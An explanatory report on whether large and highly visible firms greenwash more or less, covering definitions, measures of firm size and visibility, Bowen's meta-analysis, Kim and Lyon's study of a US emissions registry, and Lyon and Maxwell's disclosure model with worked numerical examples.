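# Firm size and public visibility as predictors of greenwashing

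## What greenwashing, firm size and visibility mean

Greenwashing is communication that makes a firm's environmental record look better than it is. It can appear in advertisements, product labels, websites or annual sustainability reports, and it can concern one product or a whole company. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of software that searches company texts for misleading green claims, cites two sweeps by consumer authorities. The Australian Competition & Consumer Commission found misleading environmental claims at 57% of the 247 businesses it examined in October 2022, and an international network of consumer agencies found such claims on 40% of about 500 websites in November 2020.

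Researchers disagree about which firms greenwash most. Some hold that large, well-known companies exaggerate their environmental record because they need public approval more than other firms do, while others hold that such companies refrain because they are more likely to be exposed. Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary, since "greenwashing", "size" and "visibility" each refer to several measurable things, and two studies that use the same words may have measured different ones.

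### Forms of greenwashing

Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions of greenwashing from 332 journal articles and found no agreed definition. About 72% of the definitions mention some kind of deceptiveness and 39% mention a gap between claims and practice, but only 11% mention intention. Under their own definition, a firm greenwashes when it portrays itself, its products or its processes as greener than they are by giving false, vague, irrelevant or selective information. This doesn't require intention, so an honest mistake can count. Dorfleitner and Utz (2023), in *Green, green, it's green they say*, give the example of a firm whose supply chain is less sustainable than its managers assume.

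A hypothetical coffee chain can illustrate the main forms of greenwashing. If the chain prints "recyclable" on paper cups that no recycling plant will take, the claim is false. If plants do take the cups, the chain could still mislead customers by publishing accurate cup-recycling figures every year while withholding the far larger emissions of its dairy suppliers. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing accurate but relatively harmless figures while withholding the damaging ones. The chain could also announce a policy of recycling every cup while its staff keep throwing the cups into the general waste. Organisation theorists call this decoupling, which means adopting a policy in public while leaving actual practice largely unchanged.

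Real cases seldom fit these categories neatly. Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, in *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, report that Volkswagen promoted its diesel cars as eco-friendly after programming them to recognise an emissions test and alter the result, which is outright falsehood. They also mention BP advertisements about low-carbon energy that omitted those products' share of the company's portfolio, which is closer to selective disclosure. According to Dorfleitner and Utz, critics accused Amazon of something like decoupling because it pledged to become carbon neutral by 2040 but continued to work with oil and gas firms.

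A common scheme classifies firms by the quality of their environmental communication ("talk") and environmental performance ("walk"). *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) takes this scheme from earlier work by Delmas and Burbano. Vocal green firms talk well and perform well, while silent brown firms do neither. Greenwashing firms talk well but perform badly. Silent green firms perform well but say little about it, which is often called greenhushing; the broader term brownwashing covers any understatement of environmental achievements. Evidence that large firms publish more about the environment does not show that they greenwash more, because vocal green firms also publish a lot.

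### Measures of firm size

Four measures of company size recur in research: total assets, annual sales, the market value of the shares and the number of employees. Hashmi, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) compare all four in *Sensitivity of firm size measures to practices of corporate finance*. In *Measuring Firm Size in Empirical Corporate Finance*, Dang and Li (2015) surveyed 100 papers from leading journals. Of the 87 that relied on a single measure, 49 used assets, 20 market value, 16 sales and 2 employees.

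Researchers usually take the logarithm of firm size, because companies range from a few million dollars to hundreds of billions and a handful of giants would otherwise dominate any calculation. On the logarithmic scale, a firm that doubles its sales moves up by the same amount whether it started at one million dollars or one billion.

The measures capture slightly different things. Assets reflect the resources a firm controls, and sales reflect its place in the product market. Market value also reflects investors' hopes for growth and overall stock market sentiment, so a young technology company may rank high on market value and low on sales. Employee counts can miss part-time workers, and private companies have no quoted market value. In Dang and Li's sample of North American firms from 1993 to 2006, the correlations between the logarithms of assets, sales and market value ranged from 0.77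 to 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Measures of firm size are closely related, but the choice between them can change a study's results. Dang and Li reran standard analyses in 20 areas of corporate finance with each measure. The estimated effect of size usually kept its sign, but the estimated effects of other variables often changed sign or lost statistical significance. A study of visibility that controls for size could therefore reach a different conclusion about visibility if it measured size by market value instead of assets.

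### Visibility and scrutiny

Visibility is how much outsiders notice a firm, whether or not they check its claims. Researchers most often measure it by the number of press articles about the firm in a year. They also use the number of internet searches for the firm's name, its place in brand rankings, its membership of a leading stock index, and its analyst coverage, meaning the number of financial analysts who publish research on a listed company.

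These measures rise with firm size and with each other. A large company has more customers, employees and shareholders, so a story about it interests more readers, and more investors want an analyst's opinion of its shares. *Earnings Information Acquisition* (2016) cites several studies that found newspaper coverage biased toward larger firms. The economists Lily Fang and Joel Peress counted articles published in four large American newspapers between 1993 and 2002, according to a summary of their 2007 draft by the investment research site CXO Advisory. Coverage increased with both firm size and analyst following. In a typical year, the newspapers published nothing about a quarter of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange and 58% of those on Nasdaq.

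Size is still a poor proxy for visibility. *The Effect of Corporate Visibility on Corporate Social Responsibility* examined companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and measured their visibility by press articles from 1994 to 2008. Larger companies had lower social responsibility ratings among the least visible firms, but higher ratings among the most visible. These ratings don't measure greenwashing, but the reversal means that a study that includes size but not visibility may find no effect because two opposite patterns cancel out.

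Scrutiny means that outsiders check a firm's claims against its conduct, with some chance of exposing a mismatch. A firm can be visible without being scrutinized, as when a hundred newspapers reprint its press release without checking it. Visibility can also have effects of its own. In *Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns*, Fang and Peress (2009) found that shares with no press coverage earned higher returns than shares with heavy coverage. They argue that the press can move prices by reaching many investors, even when it supplies no genuine news.

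The best-known evidence on how much of the press's attention amounts to checking comes from accounting fraud. Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, separated articles that passed on allegations from analysts, auditors or lawsuits from those based on reporters' own investigation and analysis. Only the original work gave the markets new information. Columbia Journalism Review (2007) stressed how rarely the financial press in Miller's data uncovered wrongdoing on its own. Roush (2007), in *Nice odds if you can get them*, quotes the magazine's figure that the most demanding sort of reporting, which draws largely on non-public sources, accounted for just over 10% of all cases. Environmental claims are probably harder to check than accounts. Dorfleitner and Utz point out that reporting standards in this field are largely voluntary and that most available sustainability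 ratings are unaudited.

Some common proxies for visibility don't clearly separate notice from scrutiny. Search volume and brand rankings mainly measure notice. Analyst coverage is ambiguous because an analyst studies a company closely but may never look at its emissions. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki treat index membership as a low-effort, highly visible signal and analyst coverage as a form of monitoring, but other researchers would use both as measures of visibility.

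### How researchers measure greenwashing

Deception is hard to observe directly, so studies of many firms rely on indirect measures. Lublóy and colleagues reviewed 111 such studies, which used 120 measures. They classified 78 of the measures as concerning decoupling, 23 as concerning selective disclosure, and 19 as using more specialised data or methods. Fifty-two of the studies cover Chinese firms and 20 cover American ones. About half of the studies use "greenwashing" to include misleading claims about social matters and corporate governance as well as the environment (together known as ESG).

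To study whether firm size predicts greenwashing, it helps to group the measures of greenwashing by the evidence they use: gap scores, comparisons of claims with physical data, and counts of public accusations.

A gap score subtracts a firm's performance score from its disclosure score. The most popular version, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, appears in 30 of the 111 studies. It combines a score from the data company Bloomberg for the amount of ESG data a firm publishes (D) with a rating agency's score for the firm's ESG performance (P), and it expresses each as a distance from the sample average in standard deviations:

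gap = (D − average D) / (standard deviation of D) − (P − average P) / (standard deviation of P)

A firm one standard deviation above average in disclosure and half a standard deviation below average in performance scores 1.5, the gap between the two. A positive score suggests greenwashing and a negative one suggests brownwashing. The disclosure component measures how much a firm publishes, flattering or not, so a high score doesn't show that any particular statement is false.

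Another group of studies compares what a firm says about its emissions or energy use with the measured quantity. In a much-cited 2015 paper, Kim and Lyon did this with the greenhouse gas reductions that companies claimed. Such studies are scarcer. Lublóy and colleagues found only seven that used highly specific data of this general kind, four of them about climate. A further 27 studies scored the wording of company reports and compared it with some record of performance, but only one of these used total carbon emissions as the record. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki combine physical data with a gap score. For 200 large European firms, they calculate the difference between a climate disclosure score from the non-profit CDP and the intensity of emissions from the firm's own operations and purchased energy.

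Counts of public accusations cover cases in which a newspaper, campaign group or regulator has accused a firm of misleading the public. RepRisk, a data company that screens more than 100,000 public sources every day, supplied one study with 15,039 incidents of misleading communication between 2010 and 2021, of which 9,952 concerned the environment. Only nine of the 120 measures in the review are based on actual incidents, and even some of these use environmental fines or general media controversies. Firms must also be noticed before they can be accused, so these counts are difficult to use in studies of visibility.

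### The choice a firm faces

The dispute about large and visible firms turns on a choice that three quantities can represent. Let G be the gain a firm expects from overclaiming, p the chance that someone exposes the claim, and L the loss if that happens. The firm overclaims when

G > pL

This simplification assumes that managers weigh gains against losses, that they either exaggerate or do not, and that every gain and loss can be measured in the same unit.

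Firms can gain from greenwashing because, as Lublóy and colleagues note, green communication costs less than green technology and can still attract consumers and investors. But Koch and Denner cite research in which greenwashing damaged firms' reputation and credibility, and *Detecting Greenwashing* adds fines and lawsuits to the possible losses. Dorfleitner and Utz suggest that greenwashing by a company like Amazon, which thousands of analysts watch, might be relatively easy to detect. They expect many cases at other companies to go unnoticed, because exposing a firm takes a long investigation.

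Invented numbers show how the terms interact.

| Firm | G | p | L | pL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure firm | 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | Overclaims |
| Visible firm, frequent checks | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | Refrains |
| Visible firm, rare checks | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Overclaims |

The visible firm changes its behaviour at p = 0.2, where its expected loss equals its gain of 10. When p is below 0.18, it has more reason to exaggerate than the obscure firm. With rare checks, its expected net gain is 5, compared with 1 for the obscure firm.

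Visibility can raise the gain from overclaiming (G), the loss if the firm is exposed (L) and the chance of exposure (p). More people see a famous company's advertisements, a famous name has more reputation to lose, and a larger audience may include more people willing to check. In the table, moving from obscure to visible multiplies the gain by 5 and the loss by 2.5, so the chance of exposure has to double to keep gain and expected loss in the same proportion. The theory allows it to rise by less than that or by much more, so theory alone does not settle whether visible firms overclaim more or less. The answer depends largely on whether publicity brings scrutiny, since publicity alone can raise G and L, but p rises only if somebody compares the claim with the firm's conduct.

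The accuracy of the checking matters too. Dorfleitner and Utz, drawing on Seele and Gatti, write that a false accusation of greenwashing harms a firm's legitimacy just as a true one does. If an honest firm faces a chance q of such an accusation, overclaiming raises its chance of the loss only from q to p, and the condition for overclaiming becomes G > (p − q)L. With q at 0.15, the visible firm that refrained in the table faces an added expected loss of 7.5 against a gain of 10, so it now overclaims.

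## The case that large and visible firms greenwash more

Researchers who expect large and visible firms to greenwash more believe that visibility raises the gain from overclaiming more than it raises the expected loss. Most of their arguments began in sociology and accounting and concern corporate responsibility or political influence in general, not greenwashing specifically.

### The need for approval

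The oldest part of the argument comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who asked in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why very different organisations adopt the same formal departments, policies and procedures. They argued that governments, professions and the public come to regard certain structures as the proper way to run an organisation. Whether or not these structures help an organisation do its work, adopting them gives it legitimacy, meaning that outsiders believe its conduct is proper and acceptable.

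The structures that organisations adopt to meet outside expectations often get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations deal with this by decoupling the structure from their daily activities. For example, a manufacturer might set up a sustainability committee because investors expect one, but give it no say over what fuel the factories burn. Such an organisation also has a reason to avoid close inspection, since an inspector would find that the factories' practices don't match the committee's minutes.

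Meyer and Rowan's theory applies to organisations of any size. *Symbolic gaps in environmental strategies* (Bowen, 2014) draws on later work to connect the theory to large firms. Large firms are more visible, so they have more need to signal legitimacy, and they face conflicting demands from more groups. A written policy is a convenient response to these demands because it can promise something to every group.

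*Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms* (Stanny, 2013) examines how S&P 500 firms responded to CDP's climate questionnaire from 2006 to 2008. Many answered the questionnaire but did not disclose how much they emitted or how they calculated it. Stanny considers this consistent with the idea that firms seeking legitimacy disclose as little as they can. However, disclosure of emissions became more common over the three years. Every company in the sample was also large, so the study can't show that smaller firms would have behaved differently.

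*Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*, a collection of research summaries from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), provides some indirect evidence about smaller firms. In one project, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham interviewed 16 small and medium-sized trucking companies in Texas and California. Public expectations played virtually no role in how old the companies' trucks were or how well they maintained them. Those choices depended on the goods the companies carried, the distances they drove and their finances. The same researchers had earlier found that social pressure did affect larger corporations in highly visible industries. This supports the premise that visible firms need approval more, but it gives less support to the conclusion that they greenwash more, because the pressure led those corporations to comply with environmental rules and sometimes to exceed them.

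### Political costs

In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978), the accounting researchers Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that large companies attract more political attention than small ones. Politicians may respond to high profits with new taxes, price controls or proposals to break the company up. Watts and Zimmerman called these burdens political costs and expected large firms to reduce them by lobbying, running publicity campaigns about their social responsibility, and choosing accounting methods that make their profits look smaller.

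Researchers first used the political cost hypothesis mainly to explain firms' accounting methods, and later extended it to environmental communication, where the political costs include inspections, fines and delayed permits. Innes and Sam (2008) consider whether firms volunteer to cut pollution partly to receive fewer inspections. They discuss the 33/50 program, a voluntary EPA scheme for reducing toxic releases. The EPA officially denied rewarding participants with fewer inspections, but Innes and Sam suggest that an implicit promise of lighter enforcement could still be good policy, because it would encourage firms to join.

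Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, cite this research as evidence that regulators inspect volunteers less often. They also cite work by Decker showing that regulators more readily grant American companies the permits they need to build or modify a polluting plant if the companies have a record of voluntary action. A large utility or chemical company can therefore gain from a green reputation among the officials who handle its permits, even if none of its customers notice.

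The political cost hypothesis explains why a large firm would want to look green, but it doesn't predict whether the firm will become greener. Through the 33/50 program, the EPA asked companies to release fewer toxic chemicals, and a company that did so would have earned its lighter treatment honestly.

### Real improvement as an alternative

The main objection to this view is that a firm that needs approval can get it by improving its environmental record, in which case visibility would lead to better conduct and accurate claims. Defenders reply that improving the record costs more than making claims about it.

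The inequality from the previous section can be extended to include this option. As before, G is the gain from looking green, p the chance of exposure and L the loss if it happens. Let C be the cost of making the improvement real, and assume that outsiders reward a real improvement and an undetected false claim equally. A firm that improves gains G − C. A firm that only claims to have improved expects G − pL. If at least one of these is positive, the firm prefers to overclaim when

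pL < C

G does not appear in this condition. A greater need for approval makes a firm more likely to do something about its image, but it doesn't by itself favour exaggeration over improvement. The visible firm in the earlier example has a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 50. If real improvement costs 8 and the chance of exposure is 0.1, overclaiming yields 5 and improving yields 2, so the firm overclaims. If the chance is 0.3, overclaiming yields −5, so the firm improves. It would also improve at a chance of 0.1 if the cost fell to 4, since improving would then yield 6.

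There is good reason to think that C, the cost of improvement, is often high. Kim and Lyon cite a large body of research finding that environmental regulation is expensive for firms, and they note how hard companies have fought limits on greenhouse gases. They also cite several studies in which a company's shares fell after news that it had taken environmentally friendly action or won a green award. These findings help explain why any firm might prefer talk to improvement. To show that large firms have a stronger preference, defenders of the view must explain why the cost of improvement would rise with firm size, relative to the expected loss from exposure.

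### How size changes the cost of talk

Wickert, Scherer and Spence, in *Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), offer a reason why large firms might greenwash more. They distinguish talk, which covers image-building and documentation, from walk, which means carrying out responsible policies in the firm's structures and procedures. In their conceptual model, talking becomes cheaper relative to walking as a firm grows.

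A café owner and a chain of 1,000 cafés can illustrate the mechanism. Each is considering whether to publish a report on cup recycling and whether to actually recycle cups. The annual costs below are invented.

| | Single café | Chain of 1,000 cafés | Chain, per café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report | 20,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Recycling the cups | 500 | 800,000 | 800 |

A report has a large fixed cost. Someone must learn the reporting standards, collect figures, write the text and pay a designer, and most of this work is the same for one café as for a thousand. The thousand-café chain pays five times as much as the single café because it has more figures to collect, but it spreads the cost over all its outlets. Recycling has to be done in every café, and it costs more per café in the chain. The single owner can see what her staff do with the cups, while the chain has to train managers,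 send inspectors and deal with a different waste contractor in each city.

The report costs 40 times as much as the recycling for the single café, and an eighth as much as the recycling for the chain. The café owner will probably recycle and publish nothing, while the chain will be tempted to publish a report and neglect the recycling. Wickert and colleagues call these patterns the small firm communication gap and the large firm implementation gap. In the terms of greenwashing research, small firms would tend towards greenhushing and large firms towards greenwashing.

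The model grew out of interviews and other qualitative research on Swiss companies. In *Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms*, Baumann-Pauly, Wickert and colleagues (2013) compared multinationals with small and medium-sized firms and found that the smaller ones were not necessarily less advanced in organising social responsibility. They suggest that several characteristics of small firms help them put responsible policies into practice. A qualitative study can identify such characteristics but can't establish how common the pattern is.

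A larger survey in Oregon points in the same direction. Ervin, Koss and colleagues, whose work the EPA collection also summarises, sent questionnaires to 1,964 business facilities in 2004 and 2005 and received replies from 35% of them. Larger facilities took part in more voluntary environmental programmes, but they adopted more environmental management practices only if their managers considered environmental issues a significant concern. The facilities reported on themselves, and the results concern individual sites instead of whole companies.

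Large companies can also save money on improvement by choosing which plants to certify. Ann Terlaak, in the same EPA collection, studied certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The standard is meant partly to improve poor performers, and outsiders may press a company to seek certification for that reason. Terlaak found that companies with several plants tend to certify their better ones, which need fewer changes. The company can then advertise a genuine certificate without improving its dirtiest plants. A firm whose only plant is dirty would have to clean it up to be certified.

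The cost argument has limits, however. Bowen cites research in which large firms benefit from economies of scale in environmental investment too. A filter on one large chimney may cost less per tonne of pollution than filters on twenty small ones. Wickert and colleagues' reasoning applies better to improvements that depend on the habits of thousands of people at scattered sites than to equipment that engineers can install once. It also concerns size more than visibility. A giant industrial chemicals supplier that few people have heard of would face much the same costs as a famous retailer with the same number of sites, although it would have less to gain from talking about the environment.

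### Power and weak monitoring

Even if environmental claims cost little to make, a firm must still consider the chance of exposure. Bowen suggests that this might not deter large firms because they help decide what counts as good environmental conduct. She defines a symbolic gap as the difference between a firm's substantive environmental improvements and the favourable judgements it earns for its environmental activities. A firm can create this gap deliberately, or the gap can arise because symbolic measures cost less than substantive ones. It lasts only as long as outsiders mistake symbolic measures for substantive improvements.

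According to Bowen, large firms wrote much of the early language about going "beyond compliance" with environmental law. They have designed voluntary codes of conduct and often control the conditions for entering industry certification schemes. If a scheme awards its label for having a policy, a firm with a good policy and rising emissions can earn the label without breaking any rule. People then accept the label as a sign of good conduct because they accept the authority of the prominent firms behind it, which Bowen calls "misrecognition", a term from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Prestigious firms also earn more esteem than others for the same environmental spending, which gives them another reason to spend on visible measures.

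Bowen expects this power to be greatest where monitoring is weak. Experienced and well-funded regulators, campaigners and rating agencies can judge firms by their actual emissions. She gives the example of Chevron, which benefited in the early days of public concern from environmental advertisements that people would now dismiss as greenwashing.

Some decoupling theorists would predict that closer monitoring widens the gap between what large firms claim and what they do. In their account, monitoring produces more conflicting demands, and large firms respond with more paperwork that has little effect on their operations. Theorists who expect monitoring to narrow the gap agree that it is wider at large firms.

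### Bowen's collation of studies

Bowen tested these ideas with a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of many earlier studies. She and a research assistant looked for studies that reported a correlation between firm size and any voluntary environmental activity. Most of these studies included size only as a control variable. The search found more than 300 abstracts, and Bowen used 70 correlations from 45 studies, with a combined sample of more than 85,000. The individual correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.46.

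The two researchers independently sorted the measures of environmental activity into three groups. Stated intent covers policies and announcements. Implementation covers changes to products, processes or organisation, such as a recycling scheme or a request for environmental information from suppliers. Impact covers measurable reductions in emissions, waste or energy use.

| Measure | Number of correlations | Average sample | Average correlation with firm size |
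|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | 16 | 708 | 0.13 |
| Implementation | 28 | 187 | 0.10 |
| Impact | 26 | 2,700 | −0.01 |

Large firms were somewhat more likely to state environmental intentions and to launch environmental initiatives, but no more likely to reduce their impact. The difference between firm size's correlations with stated intent and with impact was statistically significant. The correlation across all the groups combined is only 0.02, mainly because studies of impact account for about four-fifths of the total sample. Many of these studies used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of chemical releases from American industrial plants.

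A correlation of 0.13 is small. If firm size and stated intent both followed a bell curve, about 54% of the larger half of firms would be above the median for stated intent, compared with 46% of the smaller half. The relationship also varied widely between studies. Bowen's expected range for the true correlation across different settings included zero for each of the three groups.

Bowen concludes that firm size predicts symbolic environmental activity but not substantive improvement. This is the broadest evidence that large firms greenwash more, but it does not establish greenwashing. An environmental policy states what a company intends to do, so a company can adopt one without misrepresenting its record. Large companies also write down policies on most subjects, while the owner of a small firm may give the same instructions in conversation. A large firm with a modest policy and average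 environmental improvement would strengthen the correlation between size and stated intent without misleading anyone.

Most of the correlations for intent and impact also come from different studies of different firms. Bowen generally did not measure the gap between a particular firm's words and its emissions. Size correlated with words in one set of samples but not with reductions in another, and she inferred from this that large firms have wider gaps. Differences in industry, country or period between the two sets could explain part of this pattern.

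Large firms led smaller firms by almost as much in launching initiatives as in stating intentions, which suggests that many of them did more than talk. Bowen argues that implementation can itself be symbolic, as when a company follows the procedures of a management standard without reducing its pollution. But a firm might equally make a sincere effort that fails or takes years to show results.

To test the effect of monitoring, Bowen compared studies from developed and developing countries, of whole companies and individual plants or subsidiaries, of more and less polluting industries, and with data from before 2000 and after 2002. She assumed that one side of each pair was more closely monitored. Size was more strongly related to environmental activity in developed countries and in studies of whole companies, but the industry's pollution and the date of the data made no such difference.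 The gap between intent and impact was wider in studies of plants and subsidiaries, the less monitored side of that pair. These results support Bowen's version of the argument over the rival account, but the support comes mainly from one of her four comparisons.

Bowen's comparisons also combine monitoring and attention. A company's head office has a larger audience than its subsidiaries, and investors and rating agencies also check it more. Bowen expects large firms in closely monitored settings to seek approval more and to find it harder to maintain a gap. In this report's terms, the first effect probably comes from visibility and the second from scrutiny, but her data can't separate them.

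### The Department of Energy's registry

The best-known comparison of firms' claims with their measured emissions concerns a US government registry. A 1992 law directed the Department of Energy to create the registry, where firms could voluntarily report their greenhouse gas emissions and reductions. The department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) describe the original 1994 rules as deliberately flexible in order to attract as many participants as possible. Participants could choose which gases to report, whether to report on the whole company or only single projects, and which baseline to measure reductions from.

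According to the Department of Energy, the law also let firms report reductions from plant closings and from state and federal requirements, as well as from voluntary efforts. A participant could later use its record to demonstrate its reductions, which would be valuable if the government one day limited emissions and gave companies credit for acting early.

Suppose a utility replaces an old boiler and saves 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while rising demand for electricity adds 5 million tonnes at its other plants. A report on the whole company would show an increase of 3 million tonnes, but the utility could report the boiler as a single project and register a reduction of 2 million. A company could also choose its baseline. If its emissions were 90, 104 and 100 million tonnes in three successive years, it could report either a rise of 10 million or a fall of 4 million for the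 third year, depending on which earlier year it used for comparison. All of these figures would be accurate, so reporting only the favourable ones is selective disclosure.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported to a registry between 1995 and 2003 with their actual emissions. In the aggregate, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. Utilities that stayed out of the registry reduced their emissions. Joining had no significant effect on how a firm's carbon intensity changed, so there is no sign that the registry led participants to produce electricity more cleanly.

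Participants in the government registry that Kim and Lyon studied tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure. This fits well with the political cost hypothesis, since a large utility deals with regulators often and can use a government registry to make a good impression on them. The large firms were also the ones whose public figures diverged from their emissions, so Kim and Lyon's finding is more direct evidence of greenwashing than Bowen's correlations.

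Kim and Lyon's study concerns one industry and one unusually permissive programme. Smaller utilities may have exaggerated their records in advertisements or annual reports that Kim and Lyon did not examine. The aggregate figures also hide differences between participants. In later work, the same researchers reported that many participants understated their reductions. The Department of Energy later proposed to replace the flexible rules and encourage participants to report their total "entity-wide" emissions each year. Under such rules, the utility with the new boiler could no longer have left out its other plants.

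### The effect of environmental groups

Kim and Lyon also found that pressure from environmental groups made a utility less likely to join the registry. They measured this pressure by per-capita membership of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, in the state where the utility had its headquarters. They infer that environmental groups regarded the programme as a form of greenwashing.

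A utility surrounded by environmentalists has more reason than most to want a green reputation, and joining the registry was an easy way to get one. If the need for approval were the main influence, such utilities should have been especially keen to join, but they were less keen than others. This is a problem for the view that a need for approval leads firms to overclaim.

The most natural explanation is that environmental groups affected how likely a firm was to be exposed and how much exposure would hurt it, as well as what it gained by joining. Their members knew what the registry allowed and could tell journalists and regulators that a company with rising emissions was claiming reductions. Regulators might reward a firm for participating, while Sierra Club members might check its claims. Both presumably put more pressure on large and visible firms, but the two kinds of pressure had opposite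 effects on whether a firm joined.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. States with many Sierra Club members probably differ in other ways, such as their environmental laws or sources of electricity, and some of those differences could have discouraged utilities from joining. Utilities that avoided the registry may also have promoted themselves elsewhere. But defenders of the simple view would still have to explain why the firms with the most environmentally concerned neighbours passed up an easy opportunity to impress them.

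## The case that large and visible firms greenwash less

Researchers who expect large and visible firms to greenwash less usually accept that these firms gain more from looking green. But they argue that more people also check a visible firm's claims, and that the fear of exposure outweighs the extra gain. The utilities that avoided the government's emissions registry when they had many Sierra Club members nearby fit this argument. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell developed the argument's most careful theoretical version, and a study of 4,750 companies provides the broadest evidence for it.

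### Why visible firms attract checks

Activist groups can't investigate every company. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) cites research suggesting that they prefer visible targets because the press is more likely to report their wrongdoing. It also cites a study by King and Soule in which protests hurt a company's share price when they were about its more visible activities. If both findings hold for environmental claims, a highly visible firm is more likely to be exposed for greenwashing and loses more when it is.

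A green reputation can attract attention too. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, contrast the oil companies BP and Exxon. BP advertised its investments in renewable energy under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave it a mock award for greenwashing. Exxon had spent years casting doubt on climate change but attracted less attention from activists. Both companies were very large, so size doesn't explain the difference. Lyon and Maxwell concluded that activists react more angrily to a firm that falsely claims a virtue than to one that never claims it, and built their model around this reaction.

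### How the audit model works

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, greenwashing means selective disclosure. Their example, taken from a campaign report, is Royal Caribbean, a cruise company that promoted its advanced wastewater treatment although only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. The company's claim was accurate but gave a misleading impression of the fleet.

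A hypothetical cruise line has two environmental activities, treating wastewater and saving fuel. Each activity succeeds with probability r, in which case it is worth u to the firm. Otherwise it fails and is worth a smaller amount, d. Investors know r but not the results. The manager learns each result with probability θ before she has to report. She wants the share price to be as high as possible before all the results become public. She can publish or withhold any result she knows, but she can't invent one, because outsiders can verify whatever she publishes.

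Withholding a bad result works only because investors can't tell whether the manager has it. If a cruise line reports a success with wastewater and doesn't mention fuel, its manager may be hiding a failure or may not have the fuel figures yet. Investors therefore value the fuel programme more than if they knew it had failed, but less than if they knew she had no figures. If they knew she always had both results, they would treat any omission as a failure, and she would gain nothing by leaving one out.

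An activist group also reads the report. If the report describes one success and omits the other activity, the group investigates. With probability α it proves that the manager knew about a failure, and it organises a boycott or a publicity campaign that costs the firm P. The expected penalty for greenwashing is therefore αP. The group does not punish a firm for admitting a failure or for publishing nothing. It has to investigate before the results are public, because afterwards it can see that the fuel programme failed but not whether the manager knew this when she wrote the report.

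If the manager has only good news, she publishes it, and if she has only bad news, she keeps quiet. Her choice is harder when she knows of one success and one failure. She can disclose both (full disclosure), disclose only the success (partial disclosure, which is greenwashing), or stay silent about both.

Lyon and Maxwell look for equilibria, meaning situations in which the manager can't do better with a different report and investors correctly anticipate how managers behave. Suppose investors expect managers to publish every success they know of and hide every failure. The probability that an unmentioned activity is a success is then

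k = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ)

The top line is the chance that the activity succeeded without the manager knowing. The bottom line is the chance that she doesn't mention it, for whatever reason. Lyon and Maxwell divide the expected penalty by the difference in value between a success and a failure, which gives the ratio η = αP / (u − d). Their conditions for a firm with a mixed record to greenwash every time simplify to

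η < k < 1 − η

When k is low, investors assume the worst about anything the firm leaves out, so the firm gains too little from hiding a failure to justify the risk. When k is high, investors think well of the firm even if it publishes nothing, so it gains too little from announcing a success. Firms gain most from greenwashing between these extremes. The range shrinks as the penalty grows, and it vanishes when η reaches one half. Some firms still greenwash part of the time above that point, but none do once η reaches 1.

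### A numerical case

Suppose a success is worth $12 million, a failure is worth nothing, and managers have a 50% chance of learning each result. A "brown" firm succeeds with probability 0.4 and a "green" firm with probability 0.8. The formula gives k = 1/4 for the brown firm and 2/3 for the green one, so investors who expect greenwashing value an unmentioned activity at $3 million if the firm is brown and $8 million if it is green. Exposure costs either firm $20 million. The table shows what each option is worth, in millions of dollars, to a firm with a mixed record when activists expose one case in ten and when they expose four in ten.

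| Firm | Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Reveal both results | Reveal only the success | Stay silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.1 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 6 | Greenwash |
| Green | 0.1 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 16 | Greenwash |
| Brown | 0.4 | 8 | 12 | 8.8 | 6 | Reveal both |
| Green | 0.4 | 8 | 12 | 13.6 | 15.3 | Stay silent |

In the top row, the brown firm gets $12 million for its published success and $3 million for the activity it doesn't mention, minus an expected penalty of $2 million, for a total of $13 million. This is slightly more than it would get by admitting the failure. The green firm gains much more from greenwashing because investors give it the benefit of the doubt.

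When the chance of exposure rises to 0.4, investors come to expect a brown firm with a mixed record to reveal both results. If it reported only a success, they would assume it had no other result to report and value the missing activity at its ordinary average of $4.8 million. Greenwashing would still yield only $8.8 million after the penalty, so the firm admits its failure. The green firm would be worth $12 million if it admitted its failure too, but investors value it at $15.3 million if it publishes nothing.

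When the chance of exposure is 0.2, neither always being candid nor always greenwashing is stable for the brown firm. It would gain from hiding the failure if investors expected candour, but not if they expected greenwashing. In equilibrium, the firm greenwashes a third of the time and otherwise reveals both results.

### What a stronger threat does

The heavier penalty ended greenwashing at both firms in the example, but the public learned more about only one of them. The green firm stopped publishing its accurate but incomplete report and disclosed nothing. Lyon and Maxwell prove that this pattern is general. A higher expected penalty reduces greenwashing overall, making firms with a low chance of success more likely to disclose everything and firms with a high chance of success more likely to say nothing. The threshold is r = 1/(2 − θ), about 0.67 in the example. Lyon and Maxwell advise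 activists who want more disclosure to concentrate on firms that probably perform badly.

The dividing line rises with θ, so a firm that knows more about its own results is less likely to go silent under pressure. If the green firm installs an environmental management system and its manager then learns each result 90% of the time, investors no longer believe that she is silent because she has no figures. With an expected penalty of $8 million, she fully discloses a mixed record eight times out of nine and greenwashes otherwise.

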